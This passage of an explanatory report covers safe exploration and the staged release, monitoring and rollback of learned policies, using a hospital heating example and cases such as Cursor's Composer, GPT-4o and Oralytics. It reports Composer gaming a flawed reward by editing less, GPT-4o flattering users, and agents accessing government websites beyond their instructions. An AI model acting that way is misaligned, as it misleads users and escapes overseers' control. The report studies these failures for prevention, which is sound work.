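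Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated stockroom with space for six items. The initial policy earned an average of 0.565 per step, and the best possible policy 0.603. In 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 first followed the initial policy, then explored more as its budget grew. They checked the first 15,000 steps and found that CUCRL2 always stayed within the limit, while the unconstrained version broke it a significant share of the time, especially when α was small. At five minutes per step, 70,000 steps would take eight months, and the hospital has far more states than a stockroom with seven possible stock levels.

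*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies a stricter rule that expected reward may not fall far below the initial policy's in any single run. If a run is one day, nineteen good days no longer make up for a disastrous one. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) studies whether an algorithm can keep to a budget without building a model of the system. The algorithm uses estimates from recorded data to decide which policies it may run.

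### Tuning a controller from a known good setting

Many controllers have only a few adjustable numbers, and engineers tune them by trying different values on the machine. Bayesian optimisation automates this search by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next trial. The most informative values to try are often far from the current ones and may make the machine fail.

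SafeOpt, a version that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries only settings that are very likely to perform above a required minimum. Good trials do not pay for bad ones, as they do under a budget. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings perform similarly. For each setting, it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation, which is small near settings already tried and larger further away. A common rule allows a setting only if

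predicted score − 2 × standard deviation ≥ required minimum.

Suppose the hospital's controller scores 100 with its water temperature at 50 °C, and the required minimum is 95.

| Setting | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 100 | 1 | 98 | Yes |
| 48 °C | 101 | 2.5 | 96 | Yes |
| 45 °C | 104 | 6 | 92 | No |

The algorithm is not yet allowed to try 45 °C, although that setting has the highest predicted score. If it tries 48 °C and gets a good result, the prediction for 45 °C might become 105 with a standard deviation of 4. The lower bound would then be 97, and the algorithm could try 45 °C.

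SafeOpt chooses from the allowed settings that might be the best or whose results might show that further settings are acceptable. It tries the one with the most uncertain score. Because it tries only allowed settings, it can miss a better setting if every path to that setting passes through unacceptable ones.

#### The quadrotor experiments

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified SafeOpt to tune two parameters in the position controller of a small four-rotor drone. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre. Some of the 10,000 possible parameter combinations would certainly have crashed the drone. The minimum acceptable performance was 95% of the initial controller's, because with a minimum of 100% the algorithm could not have classified any neighbouring combination as acceptable.

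In 30 flights, no setting performed below the minimum, and the final controller was faster and smoother than the initial one. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with a setting that made the drone unstable. The drone could start each flight afresh, and five seconds were enough to judge a setting, whereas a change to a hospital's heating may take days to judge.

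*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) treats safety and performance separately, so the hospital could optimise energy use while setting a minimum ward temperature. The method can also include outside conditions such as the weather, since a setting that works on a mild day may fail in a frost. It assumes at least one safe setting is known for every condition the algorithm meets, or that the algorithm can stop for expert input.

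#### Why the guarantee is hard to obtain

The 2016 paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial satisfies every limit. The proof uses a margin that changes as data accumulate, but the 2015 quadrotor experiments used a fixed margin of two standard deviations. According to the paper, a fixed margin roughly limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole run. If the model is right, a setting exactly two standard deviations inside a limit has about a 2.3% chance of violating it. Over 30 independent trials of such settings, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50%. Most trials are not that close to the limit, so the real risk may be much smaller.

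Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt had used such shortcuts and so had lost the guarantee. A valid margin also requires an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the relation between settings and performance can be. Engineers currently have no reliable way to derive that limit from what they usually know about a machine. In simulations, a limit that was too low led to unsafe trials. A limit that is too high can stop the search altogether, according to the longer paper on this work, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024).

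Fiedler and colleagues' alternative needs only the fastest rate at which performance can change and the largest possible measurement error. If the score can change by at most 2 points per degree and the error is at most 1 point, a measured score of 104 at 48 °C means the score at 45 °C is at least 104 − 1 − (3 × 2) = 97. Engineers may be able to get such a rate from physics or a detailed simulation. The method stayed safe and performed well on artificial test functions. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead deliberately overestimates the norm from the data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm.

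The original method also searches a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than a few adjustable numbers. It suits a controller with two gains much better than a neural network with millions of weights.

### Letting the old policy act first

Jump-Start, which Uchendu and colleagues introduced in 2023 to speed up learning, can handle neural-network policies. In a run of H steps, the old policy controls the first h steps and the learning policy controls the rest. The value of h starts at H − 1, so the learning policy controls only the last step, where a mistake has little time to do harm. When the average recent return comes within a set tolerance of the best earlier result, h decreases and the learning policy controls more of the run.

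Wang and colleagues found that the right tolerance depended on how good the old policy was. A nearly optimal policy needed a small tolerance to prevent a large drop in performance, while a weaker one needed a larger tolerance so that learning was not too slow.

Automatic Jump-Start removes the tolerance setting, so nobody has to tune it on the live system. It uses fitted Q evaluation to estimate the performance of the combined policy, in which the old policy acts for h steps and the learner for the rest. The estimator trains on the old records first and updates after each live run. The learner gets more steps when the estimate supports it. The old policy also keeps learning with the cautious offline algorithm InAC, while the learner uses the faster algorithm SAC.

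Wang and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d without tuning its hyperparameters, using records of three quality levels and 15 runs of each combination. On average, its drop was only slightly larger than with InAC alone, and its final improvement was greater. It improved about as much as SAC, with a much smaller drop. They describe it as comparable overall to Jump-Start with a swept tolerance. Versions of Jump-Start with the tolerance fixed at zero had slightly smaller drops but improved less.

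The handover also adapted to the quality of the old policy. In three example runs on HalfCheetah with a nearly optimal old policy, the learner's share settled at under 100 of the 1,000 steps. With a weaker old policy, the learner's share grew quickly.

None of this guarantees a limit on losses. Fitted Q evaluation gives a single estimate with no confidence bound, so too high an estimate could lead to handing over control too early. If the hospital counted each day as a run, the learner would begin just before midnight, and a building it left cold would still be cold the next morning.

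### Capping the change in each action's probability

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy, π₀, and a new policy, π, that somebody has already optimised. They combine the two by making each action's probability proportional to

min(π(a | s), c × π₀(a | s)),

where c is a cap. Suppose c is 2 and the heating has three possible settings.

| Setting | Safe policy | New policy | Combined policy |
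|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| High | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The new policy would choose the high setting half the time, but the combined policy chooses it only 4% of the time because the safe policy rarely chose it. As c goes from very small to very large, the combined policy changes from the safe policy to the new one.

To choose c, the method starts low and raises it step by step. At each step it reweights the safe policy's records to estimate the harm under the combined policy, and adds an imaginary record with the worst possible harm. It stops before the estimate exceeds the user's limit. The proof allows for testing many values on the same records and shows that expected harm is at most

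τ + max(τ, B − τ) × ε,

where τ is the limit, B is the largest possible harm, and ε measures how much the chosen cap could change if one record were replaced. If τ is 0.10, B is 1 and ε is 0.05, expected harm can be as high as 0.145.

The guarantee assumes that the safe policy meets the limit, that the team knows both policies' action probabilities, and that the mix of situations does not change. Both policies must give some probability to the same actions, so the hospital's old controller would again have to vary its choices first. Prinster and colleagues proved the result for exact weights, but these are impractical to compute, so their experiments used approximations.

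In one experiment, the method chose training data for prediction models on three datasets and kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% limit while the models improved. In another, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles molecular design. Without the cap, over 80% of its proposals were soon unusable. Limits somewhat above 60% improved the final results slightly, because the model wasted fewer trials. A third experiment, on medical questions, did not test the policy cap but a related method that removes doubtful claims from answers. Mistakes harmed nobody in any of the three experiments. A 60% failure rate may be useful when a failure means an unusable sequence, but it would be unacceptable on a hospital ward.

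### Planning against many plausible models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of models that are all consistent with what the learner knows about the system. Before each run, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost stays at least a small margin below the limit in every model. The policy must also visit enough uncertain situations to be informative. When no safe policy would be informative enough, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the best safe policy it has found.

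With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every run, including the first. To prove this, Vignola and colleagues assume that random disturbances follow a normal distribution and that the team already knows a policy that is safe in every model plausible at the start. The team must also know an upper bound, B, on the norm of the difference between the real system and the starting model. Fiedler and colleagues say engineers cannot yet derive this kind of bound for controller tuning.

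The number of models the proof requires also rises steeply with B. For a system with two measurements and δ at 5%, the formula gives more than 160 models if B is 2 and about 27 million if B is 4. Both figures leave out a term that would raise them. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer models are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm kept within the cost limit in every run and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks.

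A version with neural networks was also tested on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres while keeping the energy lost in collisions within a limit. Starting from a policy trained on recorded drives, the car improved its reward and stayed within the limit throughout, while the version that used only the average estimate lost more energy in collisions. The experiment had three repeats, and the proof does not cover neural networks. The method also needs someone to reset the car between runs, and it limits the expected total loss, so a single run can still exceed the limit.

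### Correcting a policy without changing it

In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the deployed policy unchanged and add a monitor and a planner around it. They train the monitor on runs of the policy, each labelled only as a success or a failure, to estimate how close the policy is to completing its task. When progress appears to stall, the planner uses a learned model to simulate short sequences of actions and carries out the start of the best one. The original policy then resumes control.

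The tests used ten simulated kitchen tasks for a robot arm, with 200 training runs for each task. They compared 3,000 pairs of runs, one with corrections and one without, under identical starting conditions. The corrections raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. They rescued 369 runs that would have failed (about 45% of the failures) but spoiled 102 that would have succeeded (about 5% of the successes). On one task the success rate fell slightly, partly because the model incorrectly predicted that the robot had grasped a wine bottle, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over.

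On a real robot arm that had to open a lunchbox, success rose from 40% in 120 trials to 60% in 50 trials. With so few trials, a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from 4 to 36 percentage points. Crosby and colleagues do not guarantee that a correction helps. Their method also does not limit losses while the original policy produces its training runs, many of which fail.

### Who bears the loss

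The 102 spoiled runs show the main objection to judging trials by their average result. A robot can repeat a spoiled run, but if each run were a different patient, the system would have left 102 people worse off even though it helped on average.

A loss budget has the same weakness. In the example with 200 rounds, the learner can lose 1,000 points. It meets the limit if all 200 patients lose 5 points each, or if the first 190 lose nothing and the last ten lose everything. Using the initial policy for the first 190 rounds builds up enough budget for ten bad rounds in a row.

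*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients who each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better with medication. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers this harm rate from a half to a quarter. The paper's method subtracts a penalty for the harm rate from each outcome, so a policy can give up a little average benefit to harm fewer people.

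Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without surgery, so Li, Wu and Shi have to assume how closely the two outcomes are related. Suppose surgery is better by 2 points on average, and outcomes under either treatment follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. Surgery then harms about 39% of patients if a patient's two outcomes are unrelated, but about 19% if their correlation is 0.9. The records would look the same in both cases, so Li, Wu and Shi recommend trying a range of assumptions.

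The hospital could also give each of ten wards its own budget. With the 200 rounds divided equally, each ward could lose at most 100 points over its 20 rounds, so no ward could bear the whole loss. Learning would be slower because a ward could no longer use another ward's unused budget. Each ward could still have one round that earned no points. If such a round could kill a patient, the hospital would need a separate limit on every action, such as a fixed minimum temperature, and could use the budget only for losses like wasted energy.

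## Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A hospital with ten wards can give each ward its own loss budget. A company with millions of users can divide the risk much further by releasing a new policy to only a few of them at first. Staged release can still expose people to a bad policy, but it limits how many are exposed before the team notices and restores the old one.

### The usual sequence

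A typical staged release has five steps:

1. Check the candidate policy offline, on simulated tasks or stored records.
2. Give it to a small, randomly chosen share of users, and leave the others with the old policy.
3. Compare the two groups, and monitor the new policy for unexpected problems.
4. If the results hold, widen the share in stages, for example from 1% to 10%, 50% and 100%.
5. If they do not, put the old policy back into use (a rollback).

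Users should be chosen at random because volunteers may be more patient or more skilled than other people. With random groups, any difference in results comes from the policy or from chance.

The harm from a bad policy is roughly

uses per day × share exposed × days until rollback × loss per use.

The days until rollback include the time to notice the problem and the time to restore the old policy. Suppose a product has a million different users a day, each using it once, and the new policy raises the failure rate from 5% to 5.5%. The loss per use is then 0.005 failures.

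| Share exposed | Days until rollback | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 150 |
| 1% | 30 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 3 | 1,500 |
| 100% | 3 | 15,000 |

Releasing a new policy to only a small share of users helps little if nobody notices a problem for a month. Staging also doesn't reduce the harm a single use can cause, so harms such as injuries need separate limits. A rollback restores the old policy but does not undo the effects of the new one, for example when somebody has already followed its advice.

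### How many users it takes to notice a problem

A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups of equal size is

users per group = 16 × variance / difference².

A failure rate p has variance p × (1 − p), which at 5% is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. To detect a rise of half a percentage point, the team needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.005² = 30,400 users in each group, or 60,800 in total.

The 16 comes from two choices about error. The usual significance test requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when the policies are equally good. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The factor is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, which rounds to 16. The 2 is included because both groups vary by chance. Even with 30,400 users in each group, the test would miss the rise about one time in five.

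| Failure rate, old policy | Failure rate, new policy | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 7,600 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 30,400 |
| 5% | 5.05% | 3.04 million |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.6 million |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of users. Rare failures are the hardest to detect, and they are often the most serious ones.

In the example, the comparison requires about 30,400 people to use the new policy, which causes about 152 extra failures whether the share is 1% or 10%. A 1% share supplies 10,000 users a day, so the comparison takes about three days. A 10% share supplies enough in about seven hours. The smaller share limits the number of failures when a problem takes longer to show. If users report failures only after a week, the new policy will have caused 350 extra failures at a 1% share and 3,500 at a 10% share.

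Small trials are easy to misread. With 1,000 users in each group, a test would detect a rise in bad outcomes from 5% to 5.5% only about 7% of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be almost no evidence that the new policy is as good as the old one. A better rule is to widen the release only if a confidence bound rules out an unacceptable rise, much as in a safety test before release.

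Teams also tend to look at the results every day. If they check ten times as data accumulates and act on the first significant difference, the chance of acting on a difference that isn't real rises from 5% to about 19%. If the false result suggests harm, the team rolls back a policy that was no worse, which does little damage. A false sign of improvement is more dangerous because the team may widen the release of a policy that is no better.

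The hospital has only one heating plant, so it cannot try the new policy on 1% of its users. It can alternate between controllers from day to day, but comparing rare failures this way would take 30,400 days, or 83 years. Energy use can be compared sooner. If daily use, adjusted for the weather, has a standard deviation of 10%, detecting a 5% difference takes 16 × 10² / 5² = 64 days with each controller, or about four months in all.

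### Cursor's live training

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains models on live use and releases new versions several times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key or ignore. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

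0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show it only if p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the length of a suggestion and of possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The training method needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to users before the next round of training. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so 1% of its traffic would supply 30,400 requests in about 11 minutes, though many would come from the same people and so provide less information than requests from different people.

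The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Suppose users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Almost all of the gain would come from fewer unwanted interruptions. The acceptance rate does not measure whether the accepted code was correct.

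#### Composer

Cursor's Composer model carries out whole programming tasks, so a mistake can harm a user more than an unwanted suggestion would. Most of its training uses simulated coding sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a further stage of training that uses live sessions, because a simulator can reproduce the computer much better than the person using it.

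In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) from sessions with the current version of its model. It turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and runs evaluations on the new version. If there are no significant regressions, it releases that version. A cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one of these evaluations, CursorBench, whose tasks come from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer. The evaluations also cover code quality and the model's behaviour during a session. They are therefore closer to real work than the public tests, but they do not represent the full range of Cursor's customers.

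Jackson and colleagues report these changes from live comparisons with Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or the margins of error. If 5% of users had sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, reliably detecting a relative fall of 3.13%, to about 4.84%, would take about 310,000 users in each group. The change from one version to the next is probably smaller and harder to detect, so a five-hour cycle depends heavily on the offline evaluations to stop a slightly worse version.

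Small losses can also add up. Suppose each version is 0.1% worse than the last, which is too little for the evaluations to detect. After 100 versions, or about three weeks at one version every five hours, the model would be nearly 10% worse. A team can guard against this by comparing each new version with a fixed older version as well as with the one just before it.

#### The fall in editing

Composer sometimes learned to raise its reward without helping the user. In one case, a flaw in the reward meant that Composer got more reward by avoiding some edits than by attempting them, and it began to edit less. Jackson and colleagues write that editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor caught the decline through monitoring and corrected the reward.

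Cursor had seen similar problems in simulated training, where it watched for unwanted behaviors and sometimes added rewards to discourage them. At one point, Composer 2 began using only the terminal instead of its other tools.

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploiting the reward is harder to hide in live training than in a simulator, where a model that does so gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and notice when the model does not help, so each attempt to exploit the reward serves as a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

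Cursor noticed the fall in editing, which supports part of this argument. But it noticed because it was tracking how often the model edited, and the reward alone would not have shown a problem. The argument also depends on users disliking the fault, because a fault they enjoy would raise the reward and produce few complaints.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, supported their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks.

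OpenAI had trained the model before release, and its weights did not change in response to conversations over the following days. The case is therefore about releasing a finished candidate policy, whereas new versions of Composer keep learning from use.

#### A reward that favoured agreement

OpenAI trains such updates in two stages. The model first learns to imitate good responses, then reinforcement learning makes highly rated responses more likely. The rating combines rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and included fresher data.

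Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreement, so the new reward based on them probably increased sycophancy further.

A made-up example shows how adding a useful reward can change which response wins. Suppose a user asks about a risky business plan.

| Response | Main reward | User rating | Total with 20% weight on the rating | Total with 50% weight |
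|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Praises the plan | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

With a weight of 20%, the careful answer still scores higher than praise. Once the weight exceeds one third, praise scores higher and training makes it more common, even though only the balance between the two rewards has changed.

#### The checks before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems.

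Expert testers also spent time with each new model before release. None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against positive measurements. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI began the release. |
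| Friday 25 | The release was complete. |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Staff monitored early use and feedback. By Sunday they had concluded that the behaviour was not acceptable, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version. |
| Tuesday 29 | The rollback finished after about 24 hours. |

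The rollback took a day because OpenAI had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many of them may have used the faulty version within five days, though OpenAI does not give a count.

OpenAI's staff found the problem about two days after the full release, which is fast compared with the weeks a building trial takes. The larger failure was exposing so many users. Stopping at 1% of users for the weekend might have affected a hundredth as many people, though OpenAI would also have received fewer complaints and might have taken longer to recognise the problem.

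#### What a test for "not worse" covers

A larger A/B test would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses, and patterns of use. If people like flattery, a larger test measures that preference more precisely and gives stronger support for the wrong decision.

The ratings were also part of both the training reward and the evidence for release. The data from new users was separate from the training data, as a safety test requires, but the measure was partly the same. Training had pushed the model towards responses that earn good ratings, so good ratings from new users could not show whether the other qualities had suffered.

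The same limit applies to every statistical guarantee about a new policy's average return. If the return leaves out whether advice is honest, a policy can pass with 95% confidence and still give worse advice. Adding records tightens the bound but does not make the return measure honesty.

A test that lasts a few days can also miss harm that appears later. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Somebody may enjoy an encouraging answer today and regret acting on it a month later.

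The experts' impressions were weak statistical evidence because they came from a few people and nobody had quantified them. But they concerned a quality that the other tests did not measure, so good results on those tests were no reason to dismiss them. A team cannot stop every release because one tester is uneasy, but it can delay long enough to find out why, which in this case would have meant writing an evaluation for sycophancy.

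### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would block releases over behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, giving more weight to expert testing, and planning to let volunteers try some updates early and give feedback. Volunteers can find problems that existing measures miss, but they are not a random sample of users.

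By 2026, OpenAI was also using a method called Deployment Simulation. According to OpenAI, researchers take recent conversations from real use, remove the old model's last response and have the candidate model write a new one. They then search the new responses for unwanted behaviour and count how often each kind occurs, to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, they can make the same count on real conversations to check the forecast.

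The researchers tested the method on four GPT-5 series models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at any data from its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. They did substantially better than forecasts from traditional evaluations.

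The method covers a wider range of ordinary use than a set of hand-written tests. In simulation, the models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, which makes their simulated behaviour more representative. But a rise from 5% to 5.5% is only a factor of 1.1, so the 92% does not apply to it. Researchers also have to recognise a fault before they can count it. The users in the stored conversations were replying to the old model, so the method shows how the new model would answer next, but not how its answer would change the rest of the conversation, as months of flattery might.

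In September 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused the training of its most advanced models after some of its AI agents exceeded their instructions, in some cases accessing government websites without permission.

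OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts in April 2025 but held this model back. The two cases differ somewhat, because unauthorised access is a more concrete danger than an odd tone, and this time the whole industry was under pressure to slow down. The delay shows that OpenAI can stop a release when its researchers object, but one case is too little evidence to judge how reliably it does so.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards that start well before any customer uses a model. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed computing environments called sandboxes. When its own staff start to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. It adds further protections against misuse and misbehaviour when it releases the model to the public. Internal use is thus an early stage of release, and a model that can act on other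 computer systems could do harm even at that stage.

### An online learner in a clinical trial

Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, is smaller and more cautiously designed. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Each patient took part for 70 days and received an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing.

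Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a message before the person's usual brushing time. Its state included the time of day, recent brushing, the number of recent messages and whether the person had opened the app the day before. The reward was the quality of the next brushing, minus a penalty when a message might make later ones less effective. The algorithm sent messages more often when they seemed to help, but it kept some randomness in every choice. Every Sunday, it updated a single policy with the data from all participants.

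The team could not change the algorithm freely during the trial. Clinical trials with US government funding must register their design in advance, and changes during a trial make the results hard to reproduce. The engineers therefore had to plan for failures beforehand. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible problems by severity.

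| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | A participant gets far too many or too few messages, or the database fails to save data | Immediate email to the engineers, who must act at once |
| Yellow | The algorithm cannot get the data it needs to learn or to adapt to a person | Immediate email, but less urgent because a fallback takes over |
| Green | A fault that could distort the later analysis | A written record |

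The system had three fallbacks. Each morning, it made a schedule for the next 70 days, so a phone that lost contact could follow its latest schedule. If the system could not make a schedule, it chose each message with a probability of 50%. If new data were missing or damaged, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

The trial used all three fallbacks. The algorithm's service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones kept using the schedules they already had. Most of the other faults in the service affected one person each. By spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no red problems. In MiWaves, another digital health trial, fallbacks also took over three times when the algorithm crashed or stopped responding, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention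 Implementation* (2024).

#### Faults that a small pilot misses

The team first ran a pilot with ten people. One later fault appeared only as more participants joined, because the system then made more data requests per minute than another part of the software allowed. Small first stages limit harm well, but they cannot reveal faults that appear only at larger scale.

Clinic staff also found a problem that the algorithm's own checks had missed. They saw on a dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had messages scheduled. The algorithm was working properly, but another program had timed out waiting for its output and had sent empty schedules to some phones. The engineers fixed this the next working day. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that without dedicated monitoring, failures in such systems can spread "rapidly and silently".

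Despite the monitoring, a fault in how the system stored data made the records of 7 of the 79 participants unusable for the team's analysis.

#### Whether it learned, and what nobody monitored

To test whether the algorithm had really learned anything, Trella and colleagues picked several situations and simulated the trial 500 times for each, with messages having no effect in that situation. They then compared the algorithm's real estimates with those from the simulations. The algorithm had learned that an evening message helped people who brushed poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app, and chance was an unlikely explanation. Morning messages also appeared to help similar people who had received more messages, but that benefit was no larger than chance could produce. On a dashboard, a rising estimate would have looked like learning in both cases.

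*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later identified a fault outside the algorithm's control. Message times were based on the habits participants reported when they enrolled, and the system never updated those times. In 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days in which a person both received a message and brushed, the person had brushed before the message arrived. Those messages could not affect that brushing, however good the policy was at choosing when to send them.

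The monitoring rules covered the number of messages and the flow of data, but not whether messages arrived on time. A participant could receive the normal number of messages, too late to be useful, without triggering an alarm. Only a comparison of two sets of timestamps revealed the problem.

A second trial now adjusts the times to each person's recent habits. Among the first 20 people to finish, the scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of cases, compared with 48.8% for the times people had reported. These preliminary results cover only the timing, not whether people brush better.

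In this trial, a coin toss was an acceptable fallback because the worst likely result was an unnecessary message or a missed reminder. The hospital could not choose its heating at random if the network failed, so it would need to return to a controller it already trusts.

### Cooling systems with the old controller in reserve

Google introduced AI control of its data centre cooling in stages. If the cooling fails, servers can overheat and slow down or suffer damage. From 2016, an AI system recommended settings, and human operators decided whether to use them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next stage, in which the system controls the cooling directly.

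The recommendation stage was a form of staged release. The new policy could only recommend actions, so operators could review them and reject a bad one before it took effect. The operators asked for the policy to have direct control because carrying out its recommendations took too much work.

Every five minutes, the system predicts the effects of possible actions on energy use and temperature. It discards actions whose predictions have low confidence and checks the others against the operators' safety limits. The local control system then checks them again before carrying them out. If the AI system breaks a limit, control passes automatically and gradually to a neutral state. Operators can return to the conventional rules at any time.

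DeepMind and Google limited the system to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range later. Energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to more data. But they compare the system with past performance, not with the old controller running in the same months, so other changes in the data centres may account for part of the gain.

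*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it found no public primary source showing what kind of controller it was. Luo and colleagues later described the core algorithm in their own commercial buildings as similar to the one in the data centres. But the arrangements for handing control back do not depend on how the policy learned.

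#### Three hours of cautious exploration

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate Google project in which a program cooled a server floor by adjusting fans and water valves. The program learned a model of the floor from three hours of random changes to these controls. It always kept each control within a safe range based on past data. The engineers also limited how far a control could move in one 30-second step, because large changes can wear out the equipment.

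One model learned from the exploration data, and another learned from a week of the old controllers' records, which was 56 times as much data. Each ran the floor for about a day. Under comparable conditions, the first had an average cost of 110 and the second 118. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little about the effects of other settings. A third model, learned from three hours in which the program always took the action it predicted to be best, had a cost of 140.

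The new system could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs compared with the old controllers. It was cheaper overall, but not when the servers had little work and the water was cool. These comparisons used only a day of the new control in each setting and took place on different days, and Lazic and colleagues say that a precise figure needs longer experiments. For the hospital, a few hours of small, limited changes can be more useful than a much larger set of old logs. But a heating plant and the patients in its wards respond more slowly than a server floor, which responds within minutes.

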